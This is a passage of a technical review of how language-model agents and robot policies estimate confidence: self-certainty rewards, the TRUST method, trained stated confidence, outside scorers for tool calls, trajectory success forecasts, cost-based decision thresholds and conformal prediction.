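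In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with Intuitor's reward and kept the version of each that did best on validation problems. Average accuracy over 12 benchmarks rose from 24.0% to 34.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 39.2% to 43.5% for Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 24.7% to 24.9% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. With further training, the validation accuracy of the Qwen3 and Llama models fell to zero while their self-certainty kept rising. The study didn't measure calibration, but a model with zero accuracy is overconfident if it has any confidence in its answers. Stopping in time also required labelled validation problems, although this kind of reward is meant to remove the need for labels.

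Averaging certainty over all the tokens in a response is part of the problem. When Lu's team rewarded certainty only on the most certain tenth of tokens, accuracy rose quickly and then collapsed. Rewarding it on the least certain tenth kept more of the early gain. The team's method, SIF, sorts the tokens of each response by certainty and compares responses to the same question at several points in this ranking. To earn a reward, a response must beat at least three quarters of the others, each by being more certain at enough of these points. The final versions of the three models, which were not selected using labelled problems, averaged 39.2%, 45.3% and 26.2%. SIF still rewards relative certainty, so a model that is consistently more certain of a wrong answer can still learn to prefer it.

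The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists overconfidence as one eventual effect of entropy rewards. It distinguishes these rewards from methods that still check correctness and use uncertainty only to adjust that check.

### TRUST: separating right and wrong tool decisions

Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, apply such an adjustment to an agent's decisions. At each turn the agent can answer directly, call a tool, ask the user for missing information or admit that it cannot help. Their method, TRUST, measures uncertainty by the perplexity of the response. For each question it takes the average perplexity of wrong decisions minus that of right ones, m, and converts it into a coefficient:

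c = 1 / (1 + exp(−m / 0.1))

If right decisions have a perplexity of 1.20 and wrong ones 1.35, the gap is 0.15 and c is 0.82. With no gap c is 0.50, and if the wrong decisions have the lower perplexity by 0.15 it is 0.18. The reward is

R = format reward + answer reward + c × action reward

The action reward is 3 for the right action, 2 for a near miss, and 1 for any other wrong action. A near miss means confusing a direct answer with a tool call, or a request for information with an admission of inability.

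The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on When2Call, a set of questions about when to use tools. The plain version used GRPO with c fixed at 1.

| Measure | Before training | Plain GRPO | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of right and wrong perplexities | 34.5% | 70.2% | 35.3% |
| When2Call accuracy | 69.4% | 72.5% | 80.8% |
| Hallucinated tool calls | 41.5% | 5.7% | 17.8% |
| False direct answers | 17.1% | 24.8% | 5.1% |
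| BFCL-V4 (tool use) | 38.6 | 39.0 | 48.0 |
| ToolSandbox (tool use in conversations) | 52.9 | 39.4 | 56.4 |

In their introduction, Zhou and colleagues describe the rise from 34.5% to 70.2% as a rise in the share of cases with a wrong decision but low uncertainty. In their results section, they define the same figures as the overlap between the perplexity distributions of right and wrong decisions, which is zero when the distributions are fully separate and 100% when they are identical. On that definition, plain training made perplexity a much worse signal of error, and TRUST returned it to about its original level. The overlap measures separation, not calibration, and they report no ECE.

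Plain GRPO had a lower rate of hallucinated tool calls, 5.7% against 17.8%, because it called tools too rarely. It also answered directly in 24.8% of the cases where it should have called one. This tendency may have hurt it in longer tasks. On the multi-turn part of BFCL-V4, its score fell from 52.0 to 22.8, while TRUST's fell only to 49.6. Which model is better for a company depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An agent that calls tools when it shouldn't might issue a refund nobody asked for, while one that fails to call them might wrongly tell a customer that a refund has gone through.

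The coefficient c mattered, since fixing it at 1 removed the whole gain over plain GRPO. GRPO compares the responses to one question with each other, and c is the same for all of them, so it can't favour a response for being uncertain. It only changes how much the choice of action counts relative to the format and wording of the answer. The formula therefore doesn't show how c would push wrong decisions towards higher uncertainty, as Zhou and colleagues say it does. When the model is as sure of wrong decisions as of right ones, c is low and the action counts for less, although these cases most need correcting. A run with c fixed at, say, 0.7 would show whether the benefit comes from the perplexity gap or just from a smaller action reward.

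TRUST also extends to whole conversations. A larger model marks at most two turns per conversation where the choice of action is critical, and training adds the reward at those turns to an existing reward for completing the task. With Qwen3-8B-Base as the starting model, adding this reward raised When2Call accuracy from 43.8% to 62.3%, BFCL-V4 from 38.2 to 44.5 and ToolSandbox from 61.2 to 68.3. With c fixed at 1, which removes the effect of the coefficient, When2Call accuracy was 31.4%, lower than with the task reward alone.

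### Training a model to state its confidence

Instead of shaping token probabilities, a developer can train the model to write its confidence as a number. Damani and colleagues did so in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), with a reward that includes the Brier score of the stated confidence. If u is the stated chance that the answer is wrong, the Brier part of the reward is

1 − (u − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one

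If an answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, the model scores 0.79 on average when it outputs an error probability of 0.3, but only 0.70 when it outputs 0. As with any proper scoring rule, the average score is highest when the model outputs the true probability.

The Brier reward can't be the only one while the model is also choosing its answer. A deliberately wrong answer with u = 1 earns the full reward, the same as a right answer with u = 0. Adding a point for correctness removes this loophole. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, avoid it in another way, by generating the answers first and training only the confidence. Their method has three steps:

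1. Sample several answers to each training question and measure how much they differ in meaning. The measure is an entropy computed from the similarities between the answers, and it is zero when all of them mean the same.
2. Use Platt scaling on labelled answers to convert this entropy into a chance of being wrong.
3. Train the model with GRPO to reason about its uncertainty and then state that chance. The reward is one minus the distance from the target, and distances below 0.05 all count as 0.05.

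The trained weights form a small add-on that the software switches on after the model has answered, so the answers don't change. The method needs no repeated sampling at inference.

Jenane's team tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on factual questions like those it was trained on, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems it was not trained on. "Brier" refers to the team's own run, which used only the Brier reward on fixed answers, not to the model from Damani and colleagues.

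| Method | Factual questions: ECE | Factual questions: AUROC | GSM8K: ECE | GSM8K: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.420 | 0.52 | 0.322 | 0.54 |
| No training, with reasoning | 0.342 | 0.66 | 0.223 | 0.62 |
| Brier | 0.157 | 0.83 | 0.333 | 0.67 |
| Entropy targets | 0.072 | 0.82 | 0.032 | 0.67 |

Training with either the Brier reward or the entropy targets greatly improved ranking on the factual questions, and the Brier reward did slightly better. The entropy targets gave much better calibration, especially on GSM8K, where the Brier model's ECE was no better than before training. The GSM8K result is striking because temperatures fitted on one set of mathematics problems had worked badly on others, but it comes from one model and one new dataset.

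Unlike the entropy target, the Brier reward can help an agent learn to choose between refunding and replacing, because it depends on the particular answer. The entropy target depends only on the question, as does any score of question difficulty.

To state its confidence, a model must generate extra text for every decision. Jenane and colleagues' add-on also does not change the probability of the original decision token, so software that uses that probability would still need temperature scaling or another correction.

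## Do action probabilities show which actions and tasks will fail?

An action's probability reflects how predictable the action is in its context, which is related to, but not the same as, whether it is right. For single tool calls, token probabilities rank right calls above wrong ones moderately well if the method used to score them suits the likely error. They predict the outcome of whole tasks less well. The average over all the tokens in a run is often little better than guessing, and multiplying the confidence of each step can give a wrong forecast even when every step is calibrated.

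### Scoring another agent's tool calls

Companies often can't see the token probabilities of the agents they use, because many commercial interfaces hide them. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) instead uses a separate open model to score the agent's tool calls. This scorer receives the same conversation and tool descriptions as the agent, plus the agent's proposed call, and the software reads the scorer's token probabilities. The scorer isn't trained to imitate the agent, so its probabilities are a second opinion on the call, not an estimate of the agent's hidden probabilities.

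Most tests used Qwen3-32B or a model of similar size as the scorer. The agents were five models that the paper does not name: two sizes of a closed frontier model, one frontier open model, and two sizes of another open model.

Suppose a customer asks to return two mugs and the agent proposes a refund call with the quantity set to 1. The method can score this call in four ways:

- The verdict is the probability of "yes" when the software asks the scorer whether the call is correct, renormalised over "yes" and "no". It is P(True) applied to another model's action.
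- Teacher forcing runs the finished call through the scorer and reads the log-probability of each token in the argument values, such as the order number and the "1".
- Request-PMI (pointwise mutual information) subtracts the log-probability that the same values get when the software removes the customer's request from the prompt.
- Tool-choice competition checks whether the scorer prefers the agent's chosen tool to several alternatives.

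The subtraction in request-PMI matters because some values are likely whatever the customer wrote:

request-PMI = ln p(value | context with request) − ln p(value | context without request)

If most returns are of one item, the scorer might give "1" a probability of 0.3 with the request and 0.8 without it, which makes the score ln(0.3 / 0.8) = −0.98. For "2", with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, the score would be 1.79. A negative score means the request lowers the value's probability.

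All four scores take little computation, because the scorer reads text that already exists and writes at most one token. Scoring a typical call took 0.12 to 0.16 seconds with a 14-billion-parameter scorer on one graphics processor.

### Which errors each score catches

The table gives the AUROC for one of the two closed agents. BFCL is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a collection of tool-use tests. A dash means that the score does not apply or was not reported.

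| Test set | Main risk | Verdict | Teacher forcing | Request-PMI | Agent's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (code that operates apps) | Whole action | 0.894 | – | – | 0.788 |
| BFCL, base | Whole action | 0.733 | 0.633 | – | 0.703 |
| BFCL, version 3 | Argument values | 0.711 | 0.549 | 0.714 | 0.636 |
| NESTFUL (nested calls) | Argument values | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.554 | 0.620 |
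| BFCL, missing argument | Argument values | 0.517 | 0.573 | – | 0.528 |
| BFCL, missing function | Choice of tool | 0.592 | – | – | 0.624 |
| xLAM (simple calls) | Few errors of any kind | 0.720 | 0.750 | 0.760 | 0.710 |

The verdict works best when the whole action is visibly right or wrong. Teacher forcing and request-PMI are based on the argument values, and tool-choice competition reached 0.681 when the risk was choosing the wrong tool. When Zhao and colleagues compared the scores with the accuracy of individual argument values, the rank correlation was 0.41 for teacher forcing and 0.02 for the verdict.

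This division is only a rough guide. On BFCL version 3, where argument values are the main risk, teacher forcing was close to chance and the verdict did as well as request-PMI. Most of the best scores are also between 0.57 and 0.76, so an operator who tolerates few errors would have to block many correct calls, as in the simulation by Yona and colleagues.

When the type of error isn't known in advance, Zhao and colleagues recommend ranking the calls by each score and averaging the ranks. They report that this combination came within 0.019 of the best AUROC in all six tests, while the verdict alone fell short by up to 0.180. For calls with a missing argument, however, the reported result comes from a combination with weights learned from labelled calls. That combination reached 0.697 on a subset of the calls, while the plain average reached only about 0.62.

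The scorer's size mattered more for the verdict than for teacher forcing. Qwen3-32B was clearly better than Qwen3-14B in six of nine verdict comparisons, but with teacher forcing the two were within 0.015 of each other in all six comparisons. Judging whether an action is correct seems to take more ability than noticing an unlikely value, although two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

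### Comparison with stated confidence and repeated sampling

The cleanest evidence for using token probabilities comes from a test that changed only how confidence was measured. Zhao and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to write its confidence in a call as a number from 0 to 100, then measured the probability it gave to "yes" for the same call. The probability had the higher AUROC on all six datasets, by 0.09 to 0.18 on five and 0.02 on the sixth.

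The advantage over the agent's own stated confidence was often small. Over 2,439 items from five datasets, the verdict improved AUROC by 0.022 on average (95% interval 0.002 to 0.043). On database queries the two were roughly tied, at 0.733 for the verdict and 0.715 for the agent's stated confidence. Request-PMI did better on xLAM, where it beat the stated confidence of the three agents outside the closed family by 0.07 to 0.28.

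On 139 solutions to hard programming problems, the scorer's verdict reached an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. However, the scorer in this test was a large open model rather than one of the small ones, so the result is weak evidence for using a small scorer.

The team also compared the scorer with repeated sampling, which drew five more calls from the agent for each request and used their agreement as confidence. The closed agents produced the identical call 94% to 96% of the time, which left little disagreement to measure, and agreement had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.62. Teacher forcing and request-PMI reached 0.72 to 0.77. One of the open families varied its calls more. For that family, agreement reached 0.76 to 0.81 and the scorer did not clearly beat it, though the scorer doesn't need the five extra calls from the agent.

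### Where an outside scorer fails

A scorer can score only the calls an agent makes. If the agent promises a refund and never issues it, there is no faulty call to detect. Zhao and colleagues identify omissions as the main errors in tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and leave that benchmark out of their comparison of single calls. A scorer also can't detect an error that depends on facts outside the conversation, such as when the customer has given someone else's order number.

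Teacher forcing can even give wrong calls higher scores than correct ones. If the correct call needs an unusual value, a wrong call full of default values may be more probable. The software then has to reverse the score, and the only way to know when to do so is to check the scores on labelled calls of the same kind. The method therefore needs labels, even though it involves no training in the usual sense.

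How the verdict is read also matters. On xLAM, when the scorer generated its own next token, the verdict did about as well as the agent's stated confidence. The verdict was close to chance when the software instead forced "yes" and "no" and compared their probabilities.

Artificial errors are easier to detect than natural ones. On xLAM, the AUROC was 0.71 for the agent's own mistakes but 0.89 when the team corrupted one call in each run. Someone who tests a monitor on artificial errors could therefore overestimate how well it detects natural ones.

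In another experiment, the software showed one of the closed agents the score and the tool's result after each step, and the agent could then change its next step. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Shown to the agent | NL2BASH (193 shell tasks) | AppWorld (417 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 39.9% | 59.5% |
| Combined score | 51.8% | 73.1% |
| Random number | 44.0% | 72.7% |

The real score helped more than a random number on NL2BASH, but a random number worked just as well on AppWorld, so the gain there did not come from the information in the score. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how errors appear. Faulty Python code in AppWorld usually produces an error message that the agent can read, whereas about half the wrong shell steps in a set of reference runs produced normal-looking output.

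Averaging the displayed scores over each AppWorld task gave an AUROC of 0.39 for task success, and taking the lowest score gave 0.47. The verdict on single AppWorld calls had reached an AUROC of 0.894. The two tests used different tasks and scorer prompts, but the drop shows that a high AUROC for single actions does not guarantee a high one for whole tasks.

### Why calibrated steps do not give a calibrated task

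Multiplying the confidence of each step can give a wrong forecast for the whole task, even when the steps are perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step example. Each step succeeds half the time and the agent gives each a confidence of 0.5, so the product is 1/4. If one coin toss decides both steps and both succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the task never succeeds.

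For any two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes. Two steps that each succeed 90% of the time have a joint success rate of 0.81 if they are independent and about 0.86 if the correlation is 0.5. Multiplication does give the exact answer when each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. In the coin example, this is 0.5 × 1 when the steps succeed together and 0.5 × 0 when they exclude each other. Ordinary step calibration doesn't supply these conditional chances.

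The product also assumes that one failed step ruins the task, but an agent that repeats a failed search may still succeed.

An agent's errors tend to occur together because later steps build on earlier ones. This positive correlation makes the product of the steps' true success rates lower than the chance that every step is right. Lin and colleagues measured this gap in ALFWorld, a simulated household where a planning program can check each step. They counted a step as right if it did not lengthen the remaining plan. For Qwen3.5-9B, the product was 0.49 after 20 steps, while the true chance of having made no wrong step was 0.62. After 50 steps, the figures were 0.14 and 0.27.

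When the product of an agent's step probabilities is far above its true success rate, the usual cause is overconfidence at individual steps. If an agent reports a probability of 0.95 at each of 20 independent steps but is right with probability 0.90, the product is 0.36, while the true chance that every step is right is 0.12. In a test with chains of four questions, calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 per answer grew to between 0.36 and 0.53 for the whole chain. In the one condition with measurable correlation between answers, overconfidence contributed 0.468 to the error and correlation contributed about a tenth as much.

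A Bayesian network can represent how steps depend on one another, but it can't correct inaccurate scores that go into it. In *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks*, Custers and Aslansefat (2026) built one for four agents that prepare insurance data, fit a model, review it and explain it. They converted each agent's average log-probability into an estimated chance of success, then used the network to combine the estimates. With Llama 2 7B, the estimates were 0.88 to 0.92 for the individual agents and 0.73 for the whole workflow.

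The team then corrupted the input data. The prediction error of the resulting insurance models rose from 0.89 to 1.07, and the agents noticed the corruption in only 45% of the datasets, but the workflow score stayed at 0.73. The test was small, with ten normal runs and 20 corrupted datasets for each model, but a score that stays the same when corrupted data makes predictions worse is of little use as a warning.

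### Forecasts during real agent runs

Lin and colleagues also asked agents at every step how confident they were in the current action and how likely they were to complete the task. The agents wrote these numbers as text, so the results concern stated confidence rather than token probabilities, but they do show how a forecast can go wrong as a task proceeds.

The tasks were 300 HotpotQA questions, which require looking up several facts, and household tasks in ALFWorld. The gap in the table is the stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

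| Agent and task | Tasks completed | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four agents were most overconfident late in their runs. Successful runs tend to end early, so an agent still working near the step limit is probably failing, and its forecast should fall. Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 forecasts because its runs averaged 2.7 steps.

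A single ECE over all steps does not show this pattern. For Qwen2.5-32B, the ECE was 0.125, but the gap ranged from −0.17 at the first step to +0.32 at the sixth. Isotonic regression on all the forecasts together reduced the ECE to 0.028 but left the overconfidence at later steps almost unchanged.

In ALFWorld, the step number predicted success better than the agents' own forecasts. Its AUROC was 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.768 for Llama, while the forecasts had AUROCs of 0.533 and 0.293. Llama's was below 0.5 because its forecasts were usually higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. The product of the stated step confidences did better than the forecasts, at 0.732 and 0.662, but it falls with every step, so it partly reflects the number of steps. On HotpotQA, where most runs had similar lengths, the step number carried little information, and Gemini's forecasts ranked its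 runs better.

The planning program also identified the first wrong step, which came on average about a third of the way through the run for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Both agents stated a confidence of about 0.85 in that action. In roughly 60% of these runs the agent later recovered from the mistake, but at most one in ten of the tasks succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the steps the agents used up in recovering.

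### Token averages, trajectory features and internal states

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested whether token probabilities predict success on whole tasks. Three open coding models worked on 200 Bash, 1,014 SQL and 971 Python tasks, with up to ten turns per task. The simplest score was the average token log-probability over the run, converted to a chance of success using labelled runs.

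Averaging token probabilities over a run discards their order. Suppose two runs both have a mean token probability of 0.85, but one stays level while the other falls from 0.95 to 0.75 as the agent gets into difficulty. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) proposed Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which can distinguish such runs. It computes features of the whole trajectory, ranging from how confidence changes across the run to how stable it is within a step, and fits a simple model that converts them to a chance of success. According to Lin and colleagues, the original study covered eight benchmarks with several models and agent frameworks, and included tests on tasks from new domains.

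A developer with access to the model's weights can also look at its internal activations. In *MICE for CATs* (2025), Subramani, Eisner and colleagues used similarities between a model's layers to estimate confidence in tool calls. Mammen and colleagues extended the idea to whole tasks with what they call an action representation probe:

1. Record the final layer's activations at the end of each action, leaving out the last "submit".
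2. Average these activations over the run.
3. Reduce the average to 64 numbers that capture most of the variation between runs.
4. Fit a logistic model that predicts success from those numbers, then apply Platt scaling.

The table shows the AUROC on runs that the fit had not used, in the order Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

| Tasks | Average token probability | Trajectory features | Probe of internal states |
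|---|---|---|---|
| Bash | 0.627 / 0.510 / 0.482 | 0.743 / 0.575 / 0.698 | 0.814 / 0.704 / 0.650 |
| SQL | 0.624 / 0.702 / 0.454 | 0.743 / 0.800 / 0.726 | 0.842 / 0.837 / 0.788 |
| Python | 0.555 / 0.509 / 0.520 | 0.655 / 0.684 / 0.645 | 0.711 / 0.718 / 0.784 |

Average token probability came last in all nine cases, and in five of them it was within 0.05 of chance. The trajectory features did better using the same kind of output, so much of the problem lies in the averaging. The probe was best in eight of the nine cases. The exception was DeepSeek on Bash, where only about 45 runs succeeded and the estimates are noisy.

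Comparing only calibration error could lead to choosing the wrong score. For DeepSeek on Python, the average token probability had a nearly perfect ECE of 0.002 but an AUROC of only 0.520. The model solved 35.6% of these tasks. Giving every run a confidence of 0.356 would produce a Brier score of 0.229, almost the same as the calibrated average's 0.230. Calibration had evidently moved every prediction close to the overall success rate, because the average token probability contained little information about which runs would succeed. The probe had a higher ECE, 0.040, but a better AUROC of 0.784 and a better Brier score of 0.179.

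The probe needs the model's weights and labelled runs, and Mammen and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same type of task. It also averages over the finished run. A company could use it to decide whether to accept the agent's work, but these results don't show that it would warn the company before a wrong refund goes out.

### Robot movements as tokens

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Some of these models write each movement as tokens. OpenVLA uses seven, six for motion and one for opening or closing the gripper, and picks the most probable value for each. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) averages the probabilities of the chosen tokens and uses the average as the predicted probability that the whole task will succeed. If the gripper token has a probability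 of 0.95 and the six others have 0.80 each, the prediction is 0.82.

Training does not make this forecast match the success rate. The forecast can still be informative, because a robot in an unfamiliar situation may be less certain of its next movement and more likely to fail. Zollo and Zemel tested 22 combinations of model and task set in simulation, with 500 attempts each, and recorded the forecast before the robot moved. The ECE ranged from 0.046, for a model that completed 94% of its tasks, to 0.381, for OpenVLA, which completed 53% of a set of long tasks.

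In all 22 combinations, a constant forecast equal to the success rate would have had a better Brier score than the model's confidence. For OpenVLA on one set of tasks with an 83% success rate, the constant scores 0.142 and the model 0.150 (lower is better). Setting the constant requires past results, but so does any recalibration of the model's confidence.

Zollo and Zemel cut the ECE in that example from 0.088 to 0.053 by averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, though the Brier score fell only to 0.145. They also found that fitting a separate Platt correction for each kind of movement worked better than fitting one for the average, because some movements had up to twice the calibration error of others.

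Calibration also changed during the task. It improved until about the middle, as the robot saw more of the scene, and then stopped improving or got worse. A robot that has knocked over a bottle can still assign a high probability to its next movement, even though the task can no longer succeed.

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which action probabilities contain no information about success. The first of two actions decides the outcome, and the agent always gets it right. The second doesn't affect the outcome, and the agent picks between two options at random, so each has a probability of 0.5 even though every run succeeds. A robot that opens and closes an empty gripper on its way to an object is in a similar position.

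Their remedy is to learn from past runs which patterns of probability precede failure. A small network reads the action probabilities so far and outputs a chance of success f_t at each step t. Training minimises

(f_t − f_{t+1})² at every step before the last, and (f_T − outcome)² at the last step T

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the forecast is 0.7 at one step and 0.4 at the next, training pulls the earlier forecast towards 0.4. Information about the final outcome thus spreads backwards through the run. This is temporal-difference learning, a standard way to estimate future reward in reinforcement learning.

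The table compares AUROC on tasks that were not in the training data. The first results column gives the AUROC for the best of five simple summaries, such as average probability or average entropy.

| Robot model and data | Simple summary | Network reading output probabilities | Best network reading internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.558 | 0.727 | 0.695 |
| UniVLA, simulation | 0.567 | 0.702 | 0.697 |
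| π₀-FAST, simulation | 0.635 | 0.834 | 0.859 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.532 | 0.730 | 0.832 |
| π₀-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.500 | 0.574 | 0.684 |

The simple summaries were mostly close to chance, while a network trained on the same outputs (the action-token logits, for UniVLA and π₀-FAST) did considerably better. As with the coding agents, averaging had removed information that the outputs contained. On the two real robots, internal states gave clearly better rankings than outputs did. For the Franka arm, the network that read outputs had a Brier score of 0.228, not much better than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5 on this evenly balanced dataset.

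### How far the results extend to the strongest agents

The coin example holds for an agent of any ability, but the measured AUROC values depend more on the models tested. Mammen and colleagues used models with at most 14 billion parameters and runs of at most ten turns. Lin and colleagues also used small open models for their long runs, and they tested frontier models only on short tasks and only for stated confidence.

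*Proxy Confidence* provides the most direct evidence on strong agents, because it used small models to score the calls of frontier models. But the scorer's advantage was largest where the agent made many errors, and on the simple xLAM calls the scorer's verdict sometimes did worse than the agent's stated confidence. As agents improve, the remaining errors may be ones that a weaker scorer can't recognise. Zhao and colleagues also tested only one closed model family, so their results might not hold for another.

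Average token probability may be even less useful for agents that reason before acting, because their decision tokens tend to have probabilities close to 1 whether or not the decision is right. Trajectory features and internal probes might avoid this problem. Outsiders can't test a probe on a closed model, but its developer could, using labelled runs of the tasks the agent actually performs. The rarer the failures, the more runs the developer would need. An agent that fails 2% of the time has to attempt about 2,500 tasks to produce 50 failures.

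## How should a decision rule use these numbers?

A confidence score leads to a decision only once someone compares it with what right and wrong actions are worth. Suppose a right refund gains the company 1, a wrong one loses 9, and holding back is worth 0. If the refund is right with probability p, acting is worth on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9

If an action gains G when it is right and loses L when it is wrong, its expected value is positive only when the probability p that it is right is above L / (G + L). This threshold is 0.5 when the loss equals the gain, 0.9 when the loss is 9 times the gain, and 0.99 when it is 99 times the gain. An agent that both refunds money and sends messages should have a separate threshold for each.

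For the rule to work, p must be the real chance of being right. At a confidence of 0.95, the expected gain is 0.5 per action. If actions with that score are right only 80% of the time, the company loses an average of 1.0 on each one. Underconfidence also costs money. If actions scored 0.85 are right 95% of the time, the company misses an average gain of 0.5 each time it holds back. But a calibration error loses nothing when the score and the real accuracy are on the same side of the threshold. Actions scored 0.99 that are right 93% of the time are still worth taking, even though the gap raises the ECE.

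Ordinary code should do this comparison. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) tests the same choice between acting and holding, where one mistake is worse than the other, and reports that base models fail at it even in a deliberately simple setting.

### What miscalibration costs

Holding back usually means that a person reviews the case. If a review costs C_r and a wrong action costs C_e, acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_e is less than C_r, so the threshold is

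1 − C_r / C_e

*Confidence Is Not a Promise*, an October 2026 audit of the decision models Jev and Laya, applied the formula to Portuguese requests to a voice assistant. It counted a wrong action as ten times as bad as a human review, which again gives a threshold of 0.9. It measured loss in reviews, so sending every request to a person would give a loss of 1.00 per request.

Jev, which was well calibrated on these requests, had a loss of 0.248. A version of Laya had a loss of 0.99 with its original probabilities, almost as high as having no model, and 0.79 after temperature scaling. When a wrong action counted as much as 100 reviews, the same version had a loss of 3.04 before scaling and 1.28 after. Both are worse than reviewing everything, because at a threshold of 0.99 even a few overconfident errors outweigh all the saved reviews.

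A developer could instead ignore the formula and pick the threshold with the lowest loss on past cases. This worked slightly better than the formula for Jev at the 10-to-1 ratio, with a loss of 0.234. At 100 to 1 it did worse for a fine-tuned Laya, with a loss of 0.90 against 0.59 for the formula, because the choice of threshold depended on a handful of errors.

Good accuracy doesn't guarantee useful probabilities. *TypedBench* (2026) had models assign priorities to support tickets, where setting a priority too low can cost more than setting it too high. Choosing the priority with the lowest expected cost instead of the most probable one raised costs for the two most accurate models but saved money for the weaker ones.

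### Passing hard cases on

In selective answering, a system decides the cases it is confident about and passes on the rest. Coverage is the share it decides alone. The cases it passes on can go to a person or to a larger model, and the same arithmetic covers both. Let q be the chance that the second decider gets such a case right, c the cost of asking it, and E the cost of a wrong action. The first model should act alone when

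p > q − c / E

For a person who is always right, q is 1 and the formula reduces to the one above. If staff get 5% of these cases wrong, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.85. Querying a larger model may cost very little, but q has to be its accuracy on the cases it would receive. Those cases were hard for the smaller model and may be hard for the larger one too.

You can't infer q from a model's size alone. *Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to make ten kinds of decision about research projects, such as what to do next or whether to consult an adviser. It chose the labelled option in 89.4% of test cases, compared with 36.4% for the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Passing the small model's doubtful cases to DeepSeek would probably have added errors. Only the small model had trained on the programmed rules that produced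 the labels, but company policies can be just as arbitrary to an outsider.

### When ranking is enough

Suppose the company handles 1,000 decisions a day and its staff can check 100. They should check the 100 with the lowest confidence, so only the order of the scores matters. Scores from 0.98 to 0.9999 work as well as scores from 0.3 to 0.9 if both put the decisions in the same order. Reviewing an agent's lowest-scoring tool calls is the same kind of rule.

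In the audit, Jev made 53 errors in 1,000 Portuguese requests. Reviewing the 100 least confident answers would have caught 32 of them, or about one error for every three reviews. The next 100 would have taken about six reviews per error, and reviewing further down the confidence ranking would have caught few more. These rates come from counting errors in labelled cases, so a company can use them to set its review budget even if the scores are poorly calibrated.

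Calibration matters when errors differ in cost. A £200 refund with 0.95 confidence has an expected loss of £10 (0.05 × £200), while a £15 replacement with 0.60 confidence has an expected loss of £6 (0.40 × £15). Staff should check the refund first, although it has the higher confidence. This calculation requires calibrated probabilities, as does comparing scores from two models or two kinds of question.

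### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to turn any score into a set of options that includes the right one with a chosen probability. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to planning with language models in KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask a person for help. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls, one of them metal, the robot should ask which bowl to use.

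The language model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The software then reads the probability of each letter. For an allowed error rate ε, the rest works as follows:

1. Collect N past cases, label the right option in each, and compute the score 1 − p(right option).
2. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at rank (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it s.
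3. In a new case, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − s.
4. If one option is left, act on it. Otherwise, ask a person to choose.

With 99 past cases and ε = 0.1, s is the 90th-lowest score. If s is 0.75, the software keeps options with a probability of at least 0.25. The options for the damaged parcel have probabilities of 0.64, 0.21, 0.11 and 0.04, so only the refund is left and the agent issues it. If s is 0.85, the cut-off is 0.15, so the set also includes replacing the item and the agent asks.

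If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 are ranked from lowest to highest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right option. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model's calibration, and poor probabilities only make the sets larger.

Ren and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E whatever they stood for. On kitchen tasks with a target success rate of 85%, its plans were right 87% of the time, about the same as a better model's. But the robot would have had to ask for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with the better model.

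The guarantee covers all the sets together, so the system can be wrong more often when it acts alone. Suppose 50 of 100 sets contain a single option and 10 of those options are wrong, while the other 50 sets all include the right option. Coverage is the promised 90%, but only 80% of the automatic actions are right. KnowNo targets the combined success rate of the robot and a reliable helper, so a company that wants to limit wrong automatic refunds needs a different guarantee.

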